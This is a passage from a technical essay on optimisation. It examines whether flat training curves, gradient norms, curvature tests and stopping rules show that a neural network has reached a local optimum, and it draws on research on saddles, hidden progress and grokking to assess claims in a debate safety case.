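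Using the effective learning rate instead of the nominal one also improved predictions. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) gives a formula that separates learning from noise. When this formula was fitted to four runs and applied to two runs that controlled weight size by a new method, its typical error was 0.021 with the effective rate and 0.251 with the nominal rate.

A flat stretch is weak evidence of a local optimum, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, if the schedule would have produced it anyway. A flat stretch that the fitted formula did not predict is more informative, because something other than the schedule must have caused it. The formula is also a reason to doubt that a finished run is at an optimum, because the term A × S(t)^(−α) is the loss that further training could still remove, and decaying the rate to zero stops S(t) from growing without making that term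 zero. The debate safety case mentions diminishing returns but not the learning rate, so a reader couldn't tell which kind of flat stretch it would rely on.

### The decay-branch test

A more direct test is to change the learning rate. Suppose a run at a constant rate has reached a plateau. The researchers copy the model and train the copy on the same kind of data, reducing the rate to near zero over perhaps a tenth as many steps as the run has taken so far, while the original run continues unchanged. If the loss drops for the copy but not for the original, noise at the higher learning rate was keeping the loss high.

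To tell whether the model was making progress during the plateau, the researchers need to compare the first branch with a second one that starts later and uses the same decay. On the valley w² − 0.01y, branches that start 10,000 updates apart end with losses 0.1 apart, because y increased steadily between the two starting points, while on w² alone they end at the same loss. Comparing branches therefore distinguishes two cases whose original curves would look much alike over any short stretch.

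*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) includes branches of this kind, though for a different purpose. It decays the rate from three points in the same run, after 80,000, 120,000 and 170,000 steps, without changing the data, and reports considerable gains each time. In commercial-scale runs, the decay usually isn't such a clean test. NVIDIA switched to higher-quality data at about the time the decay began. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, the loss fell when the decay started, but the developers had also changed the data and lengthened the passages the model trained on. They note that the three effects can't be separated using the curve.

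Wen and colleagues found that starting the decay just after a sudden spike in the loss made the final loss about 0.02 worse, which could hide real progress between two branches. Comparing models before the decay is at best a rough substitute for comparing them after it. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) reports that decay mostly preserved the ranking of runs with different warmup lengths, but sometimes changed it in favour of longer warmups.

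Averaging the weights from several checkpoints approximates a learning rate decay with less compute, since the average of points on both sides of a valley lies nearer its floor. NVIDIA did this throughout its run, weighting checkpoints from the previous 500 billion tokens to imitate a decay. If the rate has already decayed, the equivalent test is to raise it, train for a while and decay it again, as Wen and colleagues did between training budgets.

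If two well-timed branches end at the same loss, the plateau probably reflects neither noise nor hidden progress at that learning rate. The weights could still be near a point like w = 0 on the loss w³, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall. Distinguishing such a point from a local optimum requires measuring the gradient and the curvature. The gradient's length needs careful interpretation because it can rise as the learning rate falls.

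## Measuring whether the weights have settled

At a local optimum of a smooth loss, the gradient is zero, so a natural way to check whether a flat training curve reflects convergence is to measure the gradient norm, the length of the gradient vector. Researchers who did this for large networks often found that the gradient norm was still well above zero after the loss had levelled off.

### Flat losses with gradients above zero

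For *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They followed the usual schedule of 90 epochs (passes through the data), with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold every 30 epochs. Within each 30-epoch stage, the loss stopped changing, but the gradient norm stayed roughly constant rather than falling towards zero.

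They then tested whether the result arose because the learning rate was too high or the run too short. They trained at constant rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and extended the run at 0.01 to 300 epochs. The gradient norm did not approach zero in any of these runs. In the longest one, the loss did not clearly improve after about epoch 50, and the gradient norm was no lower at the end.

The pattern might also have been specific to image classifiers, or caused by the kinks in their ReLUs (units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero). To check, the team trained Transformer-XL, a language model they describe as free of such kinks, on the Wikipedia text of WikiText-103. They used a cosine schedule and three constant learning rates, and the pattern was even more pronounced. Sampling error could not explain it either, because they estimated each gradient from 160,000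 images or 900,000 tokens, and larger samples barely changed the estimate.

The exception was CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of images, where the gradient norm did fall to zero. The network could fit this dataset almost perfectly, and when the loss on every training example is near zero, the gradients are small too. Pretraining is more like ImageNet, because the next token is often uncertain however good the model is.

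*Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) later reports measurements of the gradient norm in other networks. The norm fell on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT with the optimiser AdamW. It hardly fell over a million updates of GPT-2, and it rose on ImageNet, although the loss was still improving in both cases. The loss can therefore be either flat or falling when the gradient norm does not fall.

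### Why the loss stops falling anyway

An SGD update affects the loss in two ways. Moving downhill lowers it by about η times the squared gradient norm, where η is the learning rate. But the update also overshoots, because the loss curves upward and the measured gradient is noisy. This raises the loss by about ½η²hG², where h is the curvature along the step and G² is the average squared length of the noisy gradients. On average, the loss stops falling when the two effects cancel:

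(gradient norm)² = ½ηhG²

Zhang and colleagues give a rougher version of this relation, without the ½, and call their argument heuristic. With the ½, the relation gives a typical gradient of 0.33 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.10 at a rate of 0.01, for the loss w² with noise of variance 1. So a gradient above zero is expected at the noise floor, where a weight jitters around an ordinary minimum.

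In this simple bowl, a lower learning rate gives a smaller gradient, but in the ImageNet runs, lower rates gave larger gradients. This is consistent with the relation if the curvature and the noise grow by more than the learning rate shrinks. Zhang and colleagues found more of both at lower rates, though their curvature estimates for ImageNet varied widely.

They also show that the weights can keep moving without any noise. Their example is the loss 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, which has a minimum of −100 at θ₁ = −π/2 and θ₂ = π/2. The curvature there is 100 in every direction, so near the minimum each gradient descent update with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 100η. At η = 0.01 this factor is zero, so the weights land almost exactly on the minimum and the gradient vanishes.

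At a learning rate of 0.04 the factor is −3, so each update moves the weights to the other side of the minimum and three times as far away. If θ₁ starts 0.01 from its best value and θ₂ starts at its best value, the displacement of θ₁ becomes −0.03, then 0.09, −0.27 and 0.80, while the loss climbs from −100 to about −70. The slope never exceeds 100, so no update can be longer than 4 and the swings can't keep tripling. In a simulation of 2,000 updates, the weights ended up jumping among a few points. The loss and the gradient norm also kept swinging, but their running averages settled, with the average gradient norm well above zero.

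This led Zhang and colleagues to study the distribution of the weights. Consider a histogram of all the weight settings that a run visits. If applying one more update to every setting leaves the histogram unchanged, mathematicians call the distribution an invariant measure. Similarly, people in a busy station hall keep moving, but the number in each part of the hall stays about the same. The average loss over such a distribution is constant even though the weights keep changing.

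Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the starting weights, the average change in loss per update shrinks towards zero at least as fast as 1/√n over n updates. Apart from random error, this average is the total change in loss divided by n, so it shrinks in any run whose loss stays within bounds, including one whose loss is still falling as a power law. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show whether the loss is low or the weights are near an optimum. It also doesn't guarantee that the average loss approaches a limit.

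Other papers also give cases in which the weights don't settle. *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (Dherin, Avelin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple one, in which one batch always sends the weights to a point x, another always sends them to a point y, and training picks a batch at random. The weights jump between x and y forever, but the share of time they spend at each settles at one half. *Last-Iterate Stationarity of Muon with Finitely Many Newton-Schulz Iterations* (2026) proves that Muon, a recent optimiser, can hop between two points at any constant learning rate if its updates don't shrink with the gradient. In a regression with ReLUs in *GD doesn't make the cut* (2024), the loss stayed the same to sixteen digits for the last 1,000 updates while the size of the weights kept oscillating.

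An ordinary training curve hides much of this movement because it averages the loss over many updates. When Zhang and colleagues instead plotted the loss computed with the weights from the end of each ImageNet epoch, the curve was much rougher.

If the gradient is nonzero, a small enough step downhill would lower the loss, so the claim that no small change could improve the model is, taken literally, false. The size of the possible reduction also depends on the curvature. Along a line with slope s and curvature h, the best step lowers the loss by s²/(2h). With a slope of 0.5, that is about 0.006 if the curvature is 20 and 0.125 if it is 1. A debate safety case that relied on such measurements would need to state a tolerance for C3.2 and estimate the possible reduction, which can't be calculated from the gradient norm alone.

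### Separating oscillation from progress

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains where the oscillation comes from when the gradients are exact. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only if h is below 2/η. In a typical run, the largest curvature rises until it reaches this limit. The weights then swing more and more widely along the direction of greatest curvature, and the loss goes up. The swings also push the weights towards regions of lower curvature, where the oscillation dies down. This cycle repeats for the rest of training, while the loss falls over the long run. In one image model with a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature reached its limit of 200 after about 2,900 updates. At a rate of 0.001 the limit would be 2,000, which helps to explain why lower rates can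 lead to regions where the loss has higher curvature.

"Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows" derives an equation for the average path of the weights, called the central flow, which closely matched real training runs. Along this path the loss falls steadily, even while the measured loss goes up and down, and both the loss and the squared gradient norm are lower than at the actual weights. The gradient at the current weights therefore combines the slope along the path with the effect of the weights oscillating around it. To test for convergence, it would make more sense to average the weights over recent updates and measure the gradient there. A large gradient at the average would be evidence that training can still make progress. The theory covers only training with exact gradients, and extending it to SGD is an open problem.

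Lowering the learning rate also removes oscillation, which sometimes confirms that there was little else to gain nearby. In *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024), a small network trained on 8,000 examples levelled off at a loss of about 0.082 without fitting the data exactly. Further training with a decaying rate lowered the loss only to just above 0.0815. The paper concludes that the run had reached a suboptimal stationary point. The small drop rules out oscillation as the main cause of the plateau, but the decaying rate would also have slowed any progress along a valley floor, so the conclusion rests partly on the paper's theory of where such networks get stuck.

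### Gradient norms that rise in healthy runs

The gradient norm also depends on the size of the weights, which may have nothing to do with how good they are. Most large networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size. If one of these directly follows a layer of weights, halving those weights doesn't change the network's output, but it doubles their gradient, because a change of a given size is now twice as large relative to the weights. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have very different gradient norms.

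Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, uses this to explain why gradient norms often shoot up late in long language-model runs. Call the layer's weights x and their gradient g. Since stretching x doesn't change the loss, g has no component along x, so the two are perpendicular. With weight decay of strength λ, each update gives

new x = (1 − ηλ)x − ηg

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the weights becomes

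|new x|² = (1 − ηλ)²|x|² + η²|g|²

The decay shortens the weights and the gradient step lengthens them. Their length is steady when the two effects balance, which requires

(2ηλ − η²λ²)|x|² = η²|g|²

In practice ηλ is tiny, so the term with its square is negligible, and

|g|/|x| = √(2λ/η)

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the predicted ratio is about 0.045. Defazio trained ResNet-50, a smaller version of ResNet-101, with these settings for 100 epochs. The ratios in its normalised layers started at different values but soon converged to the predicted one and stayed there.

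When a schedule lowers the learning rate to 1% of its peak, the predicted ratio rises tenfold. The actual ratio also climbs, but it lags near the end of a run because small updates change the weights slowly. Defazio tested this on a language model with 120 million weights, trained on 200 billion tokens of educational web text with a cosine schedule. The gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. A run of 10 billion tokens, a common length for comparing optimisers, was too short to show the effect.

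Defazio's remedy is to lower the weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, which keeps the predicted ratio constant. This removed most of the late rise and noticeably lowered the loss. On ImageNet it removed the sharp rise at the end but left a slower, unexplained rise over the whole run. The derivation is only approximate for language models, because their normalisation layers don't directly follow every layer of weights. Even so, the remedy's success is good evidence that much of the rise came from weight decay and the learning-rate schedule rather than from the model moving away from an optimum. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) traces some late spikes in the loss to the same combination of normalisation and weight decay.

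Defazio's measurements are not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, because Defazio logged the gradient of a single batch, as is usual in training, while Zhang's team averaged over a very large sample. Random noise can dominate a batch gradient even at an exact minimum. If the true gradient has norm 0.1 and the batch noise has norm 1, the logged norm is typically about 1.005, and reaching a stationary point would lower it only to 1. A logged gradient norm that levels off is therefore weak evidence about the true gradient.

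### Testing the curvature

Even a gradient of exactly zero doesn't show that the weights are at a local optimum, because they could be at a saddle. The loss w² − y² has zero gradient at the origin, with curvature 2 along w and −2 along y, so a small move along y in either direction lowers the loss. One direction of negative curvature is enough to show that a stationary point is not a local optimum. The distinction matters in practice because training can stay near a saddle for a long time before the loss drops.

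The Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, gives the curvature in every direction. For a network with 124 million weights, it has about 15 quadrillion entries, far too many to compute. But software can multiply the Hessian by a chosen vector in about the time a few gradient computations take. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Hessian turns it towards the direction of strongest curvature, and a variation of this method finds the most negative curvature.

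Failing to find negative curvature is much weaker evidence than finding it. Noise can hide a slightly negative value, and large networks have many directions with curvature near zero. Zero curvature doesn't establish that a point is a minimum, since w³ has zero slope and zero curvature at w = 0 but no minimum there. The local learning coefficient, which measures how the volume of low-loss weights around a point grows with the loss allowed, can provide more information about such flat regions.

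A cruder test is to nudge the weights and continue training. Pfau wanted a similar test for debate. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) tried this on a plateau late in training. Some nudges died away while others grew, and the distance between the nudged and original weights never shrank to zero. This could mean a flat valley, nearby saddles or several minima, so the test gave better evidence against the weights settling at a single point than for any one of these explanations.

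One could also search for a stationary point directly. Earlier researchers did this to argue that neural networks have few bad local minima, but *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) found that such searches often stop at points that aren't stationary. The methods use the curvature to predict which step will bring the gradient to zero. They can fail where the curvature along the gradient is zero, because the loss there is locally a straight slope and no small step makes it gentler.

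One of their examples, restricted to a single weight, is the loss ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 40. Its slope is x³ − 6x + 9 and its curvature is 3x² − 6. The only stationary point is at x = −3, where the loss is 6.25. At x = √2 the curvature is zero and the slope is about 3.34, less than at any nearby point. A search for a smaller slope can get stuck there, at a loss of about 47.7. On a plot that also includes the much steeper starting point, the slope may look close to zero.

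Frye and colleagues then ran 100 searches on a small network trained to reproduce 10,000 tiny images of handwritten digits. Only 14% ended at likely stationary points. Another 28% ended in regions where almost all of the gradient lay in directions of zero curvature, and the rest met neither criterion. One search in the 28% group ended with a squared gradient norm of 0.00002, while the values the team saw in ordinary training of that network ranged from 0.0001 to 50. Someone using a cutoff that looks strict compared with those training values would therefore have counted the endpoint as stationary.

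These percentages come from special search methods applied to very small networks, so they don't carry over to ordinary training. They still undermine the idea that a "small" gradient norm is enough to identify a stationary point.

### What a computer can check

No efficient test is likely to determine, for every loss, whether the weights are at a local minimum. Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi proved in 1987 that checking local optimality is NP-hard in general, so a method that was efficient in all cases would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The difficulty arises at points where the first and second derivatives don't determine the answer, and it depends on how a great many directions combine. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular network could still be easy to check.

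*Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) gives a test for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The main obstacle is that the loss can have a kink where a training example puts a ReLU's input at exactly zero, so the slope there depends on which way the weights move. With M such cases, the space around the weights can divide into up to 2^M regions, each with its own slope.

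The test first checks a generalised version of the zero-gradient condition, then whether the loss falls to first order in any direction, and finally the curvature in directions where the slope is zero. Yun and colleagues show that the slope check needs only about 2M directions, because each one lies on the edge of many regions. The test either finds a direction that lowers the loss, confirms a local minimum, or shows that the point meets the usual second-order conditions but may or may not be a local minimum.

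The computation needed for the curvature check grows exponentially only with the number of kinks that have a direction of zero slope. Such kinks were rare in 280 training runs on artificial data. In the largest networks, with 1,000 inputs and 10 hidden units, runs ended with an average of 1,058 examples on kinks, of which fewer than one on average had a direction of zero slope. The check is therefore practical in principle, but it applies to exact points that real training only approaches. Yun and colleagues left a robust numerical version and an extension to deeper networks for later work.

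### Rules for when to stop

In practice, developers often use simpler rules. Patience-based early stopping, a family of rules that Lutz Prechelt studied in the 1990s, typically works as follows:

1. Set aside validation data, and measure the model's loss on it at regular intervals.
2. If the loss beats the best value so far by a chosen margin, save the weights and reset a counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
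3. When the counter reaches a chosen limit, called the patience, stop and restore the saved weights.

An early-stopping rule is meant to save computing time and prevent overfitting, in which a model improves on its training data but gets worse on new data. If the rule stops a run because of overfitting, the training loss may still be falling, so the stop is not evidence of a local optimum. If it stops a run whose loss follows a power law, that shows only that the next improvement is smaller than the margin the rule requires.

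A similar patience rule lowers the learning rate when progress stalls, but it can do so too early. In *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion (2020) trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy stopped rising at around epoch 50, but lowering the rate then led to worse final accuracy than waiting until epoch 150. The weights kept moving away from their starting point until about epoch 150. When the researchers applied a patience rule to this distance instead of to accuracy, it lowered the rate at around epoch 140 and the model reached top accuracy. Distance is also an imperfect measure, since weights can drift along a flat valley of the loss without any benefit.

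Georg Pflug proposed a test in 1983 that looks at the direction of successive gradients:

1. At each update, compute the inner product of the current and previous batch gradients, by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. It is positive if the gradients roughly agree and negative if they oppose each other.
2. Average these products over the updates since the learning rate last changed.
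3. After an initial waiting period, declare the run stationary if the average is negative.

*Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant step size* (2017) explains that successive gradients mostly agree while the weights are moving towards a minimum and disagree once they are wandering around it. For the one-weight quadratic with noise variance σ², the average product of successive gradients at the noise floor is −ηhσ²/(2 − ηh), which is negative, as expected.

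This signal is very small. For the loss w² with noise of variance 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the average product is about −0.01, while single products vary by about 1. Averaging over n updates reduces the random error to about 1/√n, so the test needs well over 10,000 updates to distinguish the signal from zero, although the weight settles within roughly a hundred.

Pesme and colleagues prove that this is a general problem on quadratic losses. After a cut in the learning rate to η, the test needs on the order of 1/η² updates, but the weights need only about 1/η to settle again. If the test runs for far fewer updates than it needs, its result at small learning rates is close to random. In their experiment on a simple regression, the test repeatedly signaled convergence too early. Each false alarm cut the learning rate, until the rate was almost zero and the test itself had caused the loss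 to plateau.

The test can also fail to detect that a run has settled. Many optimisers use momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. *Understanding and Detecting Convergence for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* (2020) notes that with high momentum the average product can stay positive after the run has become stationary.

Lang, Zhang and Xiao (2019), in *Using Statistics to Automate Stochastic Optimization*, built a more careful test on a condition that Sho Yaida had derived. Once the distribution of the weights has settled, their average squared length no longer changes. Without momentum, an update changes the squared length by −2η(x·g) + η²|g|², where x·g is the inner product of the weights and the gradient. These terms must cancel on average, so

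average of x·g = ½η × average of |g|²

This holds for any loss and any learning rate, provided a settled distribution exists. Lang and colleagues discard the first half of their measurements and group the rest into blocks, because neighbouring updates are too alike to count as independent. They cut the learning rate only if a confidence interval shows that the two sides are within about 2% of each other. Their method matched hand-tuned schedules on several tasks, although Pesme and colleagues consider it too slow to act.

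The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a settled distribution, because it checks only the length of the weights. In a layer followed by normalisation, that length has no effect on the output. Defazio's layers reached their steady ratio early in the run and kept it while the network went on learning, so weights could pass this test long before the model stopped changing in ways that matter.

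### The comparison with Markov chain simulation

Lang and colleagues took their statistical methods from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of simulations for sampling from complicated distributions. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its current one, and SGD with a constant learning rate is an example. The early states of a simulated chain reflect where it started, so statisticians need to know when it has reached its long-run distribution.

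Users of Markov chain Monte Carlo commonly run several chains from widely separated starting points and compare the variation between chains with the variation within each one. If the chains disagree, at least one has not converged. But chains that agree may all have missed the same region, so agreement doesn't prove convergence.

The earlier loss has a poor minimum at w = −1 and a better one at w = 2. A slightly noisy run that has settled near w = −1 would pass any test based on its own history. A second run started at w = 3 would reveal the better minimum, but one started at w = −2 would also settle near w = −1.

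The comparison is limited because a Markov chain simulation has one target distribution, while training can have many local optima. The runs at w = −1 and w = 2 differ even though both have converged locally. In the debate safety case, a result like this would count against C3.3, the claim that the equilibrium is global, but not against C3.2.

Agreement between runs is even weaker evidence of convergence for large networks than for Markov chains. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, changing the random seed barely changed the loss, so runs that differ only in seed can have nearly the same loss halfway through training, when all of them are still far from convergence.

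## Plateaus that end in sudden improvement

Separate runs can also give similar results because they are all stuck on the same plateau. On some tasks, the loss barely moves for most of training and then drops sharply, without any change to the data, the learning rate or any other setting.

### Waiting near a saddle

A saddle can produce this pattern. Suppose that the loss curves downwards with curvature c in one direction, and that the weights start a small distance ε from the saddle in that direction. The downhill slope is c times the distance, so the weights speed up as they move away. After time t (the learning rate times the number of updates), the distance is roughly

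ε × e^(ct)

The distance from the saddle grows from ε to 1 in a time of about ln(1/ε)/c, where c is the curvature. With c = 1, this time is 6.9 for ε = 0.001 and 13.8 for ε = 0.000001, so starting a thousand times closer to the saddle only doubles it. Reducing the curvature to 0.01 makes the time a hundred times as long.

A network with two weights can produce the whole curve. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and must learn to return the input unchanged, so its loss is ½(1 − ab)². The loss has a saddle at a = b = 0, with c = 1. The table shows gradient descent from a = b = 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.1.

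| Updates | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.486 |
| 60 | 0.418 |
| 70 | 0.180 |
| 80 | 0.012 |

The first 50 updates remove less than 3% of the loss, and the next 30 remove almost all the rest. The gradient norm is 0.0014 at the start, when the network has learned nothing, but 0.20 at update 80.

If we add a second pair of weights that has to learn to multiply by 0.1, the first pair reduces the total loss from 0.505 to 0.005 by update 100, and training would look finished on a plot. The loss then stays within about 2% of 0.005 until around update 350, and the second pair doesn't halve it until about update 530.

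In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) derive the same behaviour for much larger networks of this kind. The network learns a feature of strength σ after a time of about ln(1/ρ)/(2σ), where ρ sets the scale of the starting weights, so it learns the strongest features first. Its internal directions line up with those in the data before any feature visibly lowers the loss.

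Waits can also grow from one saddle to the next. While the weights are leaving one saddle, upward curvature in another direction can pull them towards the exact centre of the next, which makes the next ε smaller. *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2* (2020) describes a constructed loss in which each wait is at least the previous wait multiplied by the ratio of upward to downward curvature. With a ratio of 4, a wait of 100 updates would be followed by waits of at least 400, 1,600 and 6,400.

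Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) showed in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* that adding small random changes to the weights prevents this exponential slowdown. But the batch noise in SGD may not have the same effect. In the two-weight network, each example's gradient for a is proportional to b, and its gradient for b is proportional to a, so both the gradient and the noise vanish at the saddle, where a and b are zero.

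It is uncertain how much of this applies to real networks. Researchers have proved that training moves from saddle to saddle in some simple networks, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

### What changes while the loss is flat

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can produce similar curves. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on tasks with known solutions. In the main task, the model reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16, then outputs the first number followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, minus 17 if the sum is 17 or more. They trained a single-layer model at a constant learning rate, using 256 new sequences for every update. The model therefore had no fixed dataset to memorise, and its training and test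 losses were practically the same.

Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely fell, and then it dropped rapidly to its optimum. During the plateau, the model had already learned the easy part of the task, copying the first number. On four-digit addition, it similarly learned the leading digit of the answer, which can only be 0 or 1.

A transformer's attention determines how much each output draws on each earlier position. To add two neighbouring numbers, the model needs to attend to both. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on the correct positions, which rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8 over the run. Much of the early rise happened while the loss was flat.

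Gopalani and Hu then tested whether slow learning of attention caused the plateau. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start made the model learn faster, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau. When they started a model with the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) and attention weights of a finished model and trained only the later layers, there was no significant plateau. Starting with only the finished embeddings, or with the finished layers that follow attention, did not help. This is good evidence that slow learning of attention caused the plateau, though they don't know why models learn it so slowly.

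None of this was visible in the loss, but the outputs showed that something was wrong. Within about 50 steps, the model was repeating itself so much that around 80% of its output numbers equalled the next one. Its internal representations at different positions had become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 (1 means exactly the same direction). This counts in favour of E4.2, because a spot check of a few outputs would have shown that the model had not learned the task, which the loss curve did not reveal.

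When the task was to reorder a list, the repetition faded by about step 100. The model then gave the right numbers in the wrong order, so a reader would have had to check the answer to notice the error.

Plateaus can also last much longer. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024), a BERT model learned to fill in the missing entries of 7-by-7 matrices whose visible entries followed a simple pattern. Its loss dropped suddenly at around step 15,000 of 50,000. Until then, the model copied the visible entries and gave almost exactly 0 for the missing ones. Its average squared error on the missing entries was 0.224, close to the 2/9 (about 0.222) it would get by always answering 0.

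Gopalani and Hu also looked for the same symptoms in large language models. They had early checkpoints of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, generate eight-token answers to 100 simple science questions. The similarity of the internal representations was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, with 7 billion weights, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. So repetition and near-parallel representations occur in large models, but only very early in these runs, and the measurements don't establish that the loss plateaued at the same time.

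### Progress that partial credit cannot reveal

On some tasks, a model gains nothing from being nearly right. In a sparse parity task, each input is a string of n random signs, +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the signs at k secret positions. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions, and a guess with two of the three positions right predicts the label no better than chance.

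In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on such tasks. Most of them stayed at chance for a long time and then learned the rule abruptly. Two results suggest that SGD did not find the rule by random search. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, which never happened in a million runs, and runs with the same starting weights took similar times even when they saw different data.

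Barak and colleagues conclude that the networks were making steady progress. In the cases they could analyse, the average gradient is slightly larger for weights at the secret positions, and these small differences build up over many updates. The largest change in any weight since the start of training rose gradually while the loss was flat. This measure also distinguished real learning from training on noise.

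They also prove that an idealised network with k of at least 3 has an error of 49% or more for almost all of its training time, where guessing gives 50%. This share of training time approaches 100% as n grows. On a task like this, successful training normally includes a long plateau at chance, so the plateau is very weak evidence about whether the run has converged.

### Grokking

In grokking, performance on held-out examples jumps long after the training loss has become low. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer in *Grokking* to fill in a table of division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at 97, using half of the table as training data. Accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 updates, but accuracy on the other half hardly improved before 100,000 updates and took close to a million to catch up. When the model trained on only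 25 to 30% of a different table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50%.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network used waves of five key frequencies to turn each number into angles, add the angles and read off the answer.

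This gave them two measures of the method's development. Restricted loss measures performance with only the five key frequencies kept in the network's output, and it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss measures performance on the training data with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

| Passes through the data | Test loss | Inside the network |
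| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | High | The network memorises the training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | The general method forms, and the weights shrink |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Weight decay removes the memorised answers |

The training loss was also flat during the second phase, because there was almost no room left to improve on the training data. But the weights were still changing, because weight decay was shrinking them and pushing the network towards the general method, which needed smaller weights. Nanda's networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, although Power and colleagues produced their longest delay without any weight decay.

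This difference from the earlier plateaus affects which test to use. During a plateau like those in Gopalani and Hu, the model does badly on the task it is training on. Before grokking, a spot check on training questions would find nearly perfect answers, and only new questions would reveal the problem. Grokking also needs a fixed dataset, as Gopalani and Hu point out, so it is probably less of a concern for debate training that keeps generating new questions.

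### Single skills inside a smooth loss

A language model learns many skills at once, so its overall loss can fall smoothly even if each skill has its own plateau. Suppose the loss is an average over a thousand equally common skills. If the model suddenly masters one and the loss on that skill falls by 1, the overall loss falls by only 0.001. Changing the random seed shifted the loss by about that much in the experiments of Luo and colleagues.

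Many sudden steps can add up to a smooth power law. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) describes a model in which some skills are much more common than others, and training learns the most common first, each along an S-shaped curve. Suppose, for example, that the k-th most common skill matters in a share of the data proportional to 1/k². If its curvature c is proportional to that share, the wait for it is proportional to k². Once the first K skills are learned, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/K and the training time so far is roughly proportional to K², so the loss falls as one over the square root of time. At every point on this curve, most of the unlearned skills are still on their plateaus, and the rarest have the longest waits.

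Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such steps in a model they trained to add three-digit numbers. They grouped the examples by the shape of their individual loss curves, which separated the digit positions. When they also split each example's loss by the direction in which the weights had moved, they could identify the skill of carrying a digit. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) found that sharp drops in the loss coincided with learning some skills, such as copying known facts, but that others that built on copying appeared without a sharp transition.

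Evidence from larger models is more mixed. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. Benchmark results kept improving after the loss on related training examples had levelled off. The correlation between this loss and benchmark accuracy was −0.04 for maths, −0.07 for code, 0.64 for common sense and 0.79 for specialised science questions. A strong negative correlation would be expected, since loss should fall as accuracy rises.

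OLMoE sends each input through a selection of subnetworks, called experts. As training went on, different inputs came to take more similar routes, and a measure of this similarity correlated strongly with accuracy in all four areas, with absolute correlations above 0.92. But with at most ten checkpoints, almost any two quantities that change steadily will be highly correlated. The sharp jumps that Li and colleagues show for groups of test questions also come partly from the grouping, because they grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them correctly every time.

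In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also object that Li's team fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the improvement may not come from pretraining alone. They instead trained models with 35 to 130 million weights for 2,000 steps and tested them without fine-tuning, using pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. They sorted the pairs by whether the phrase that determines which sentence is grammatical had appeared word for word in the training text.

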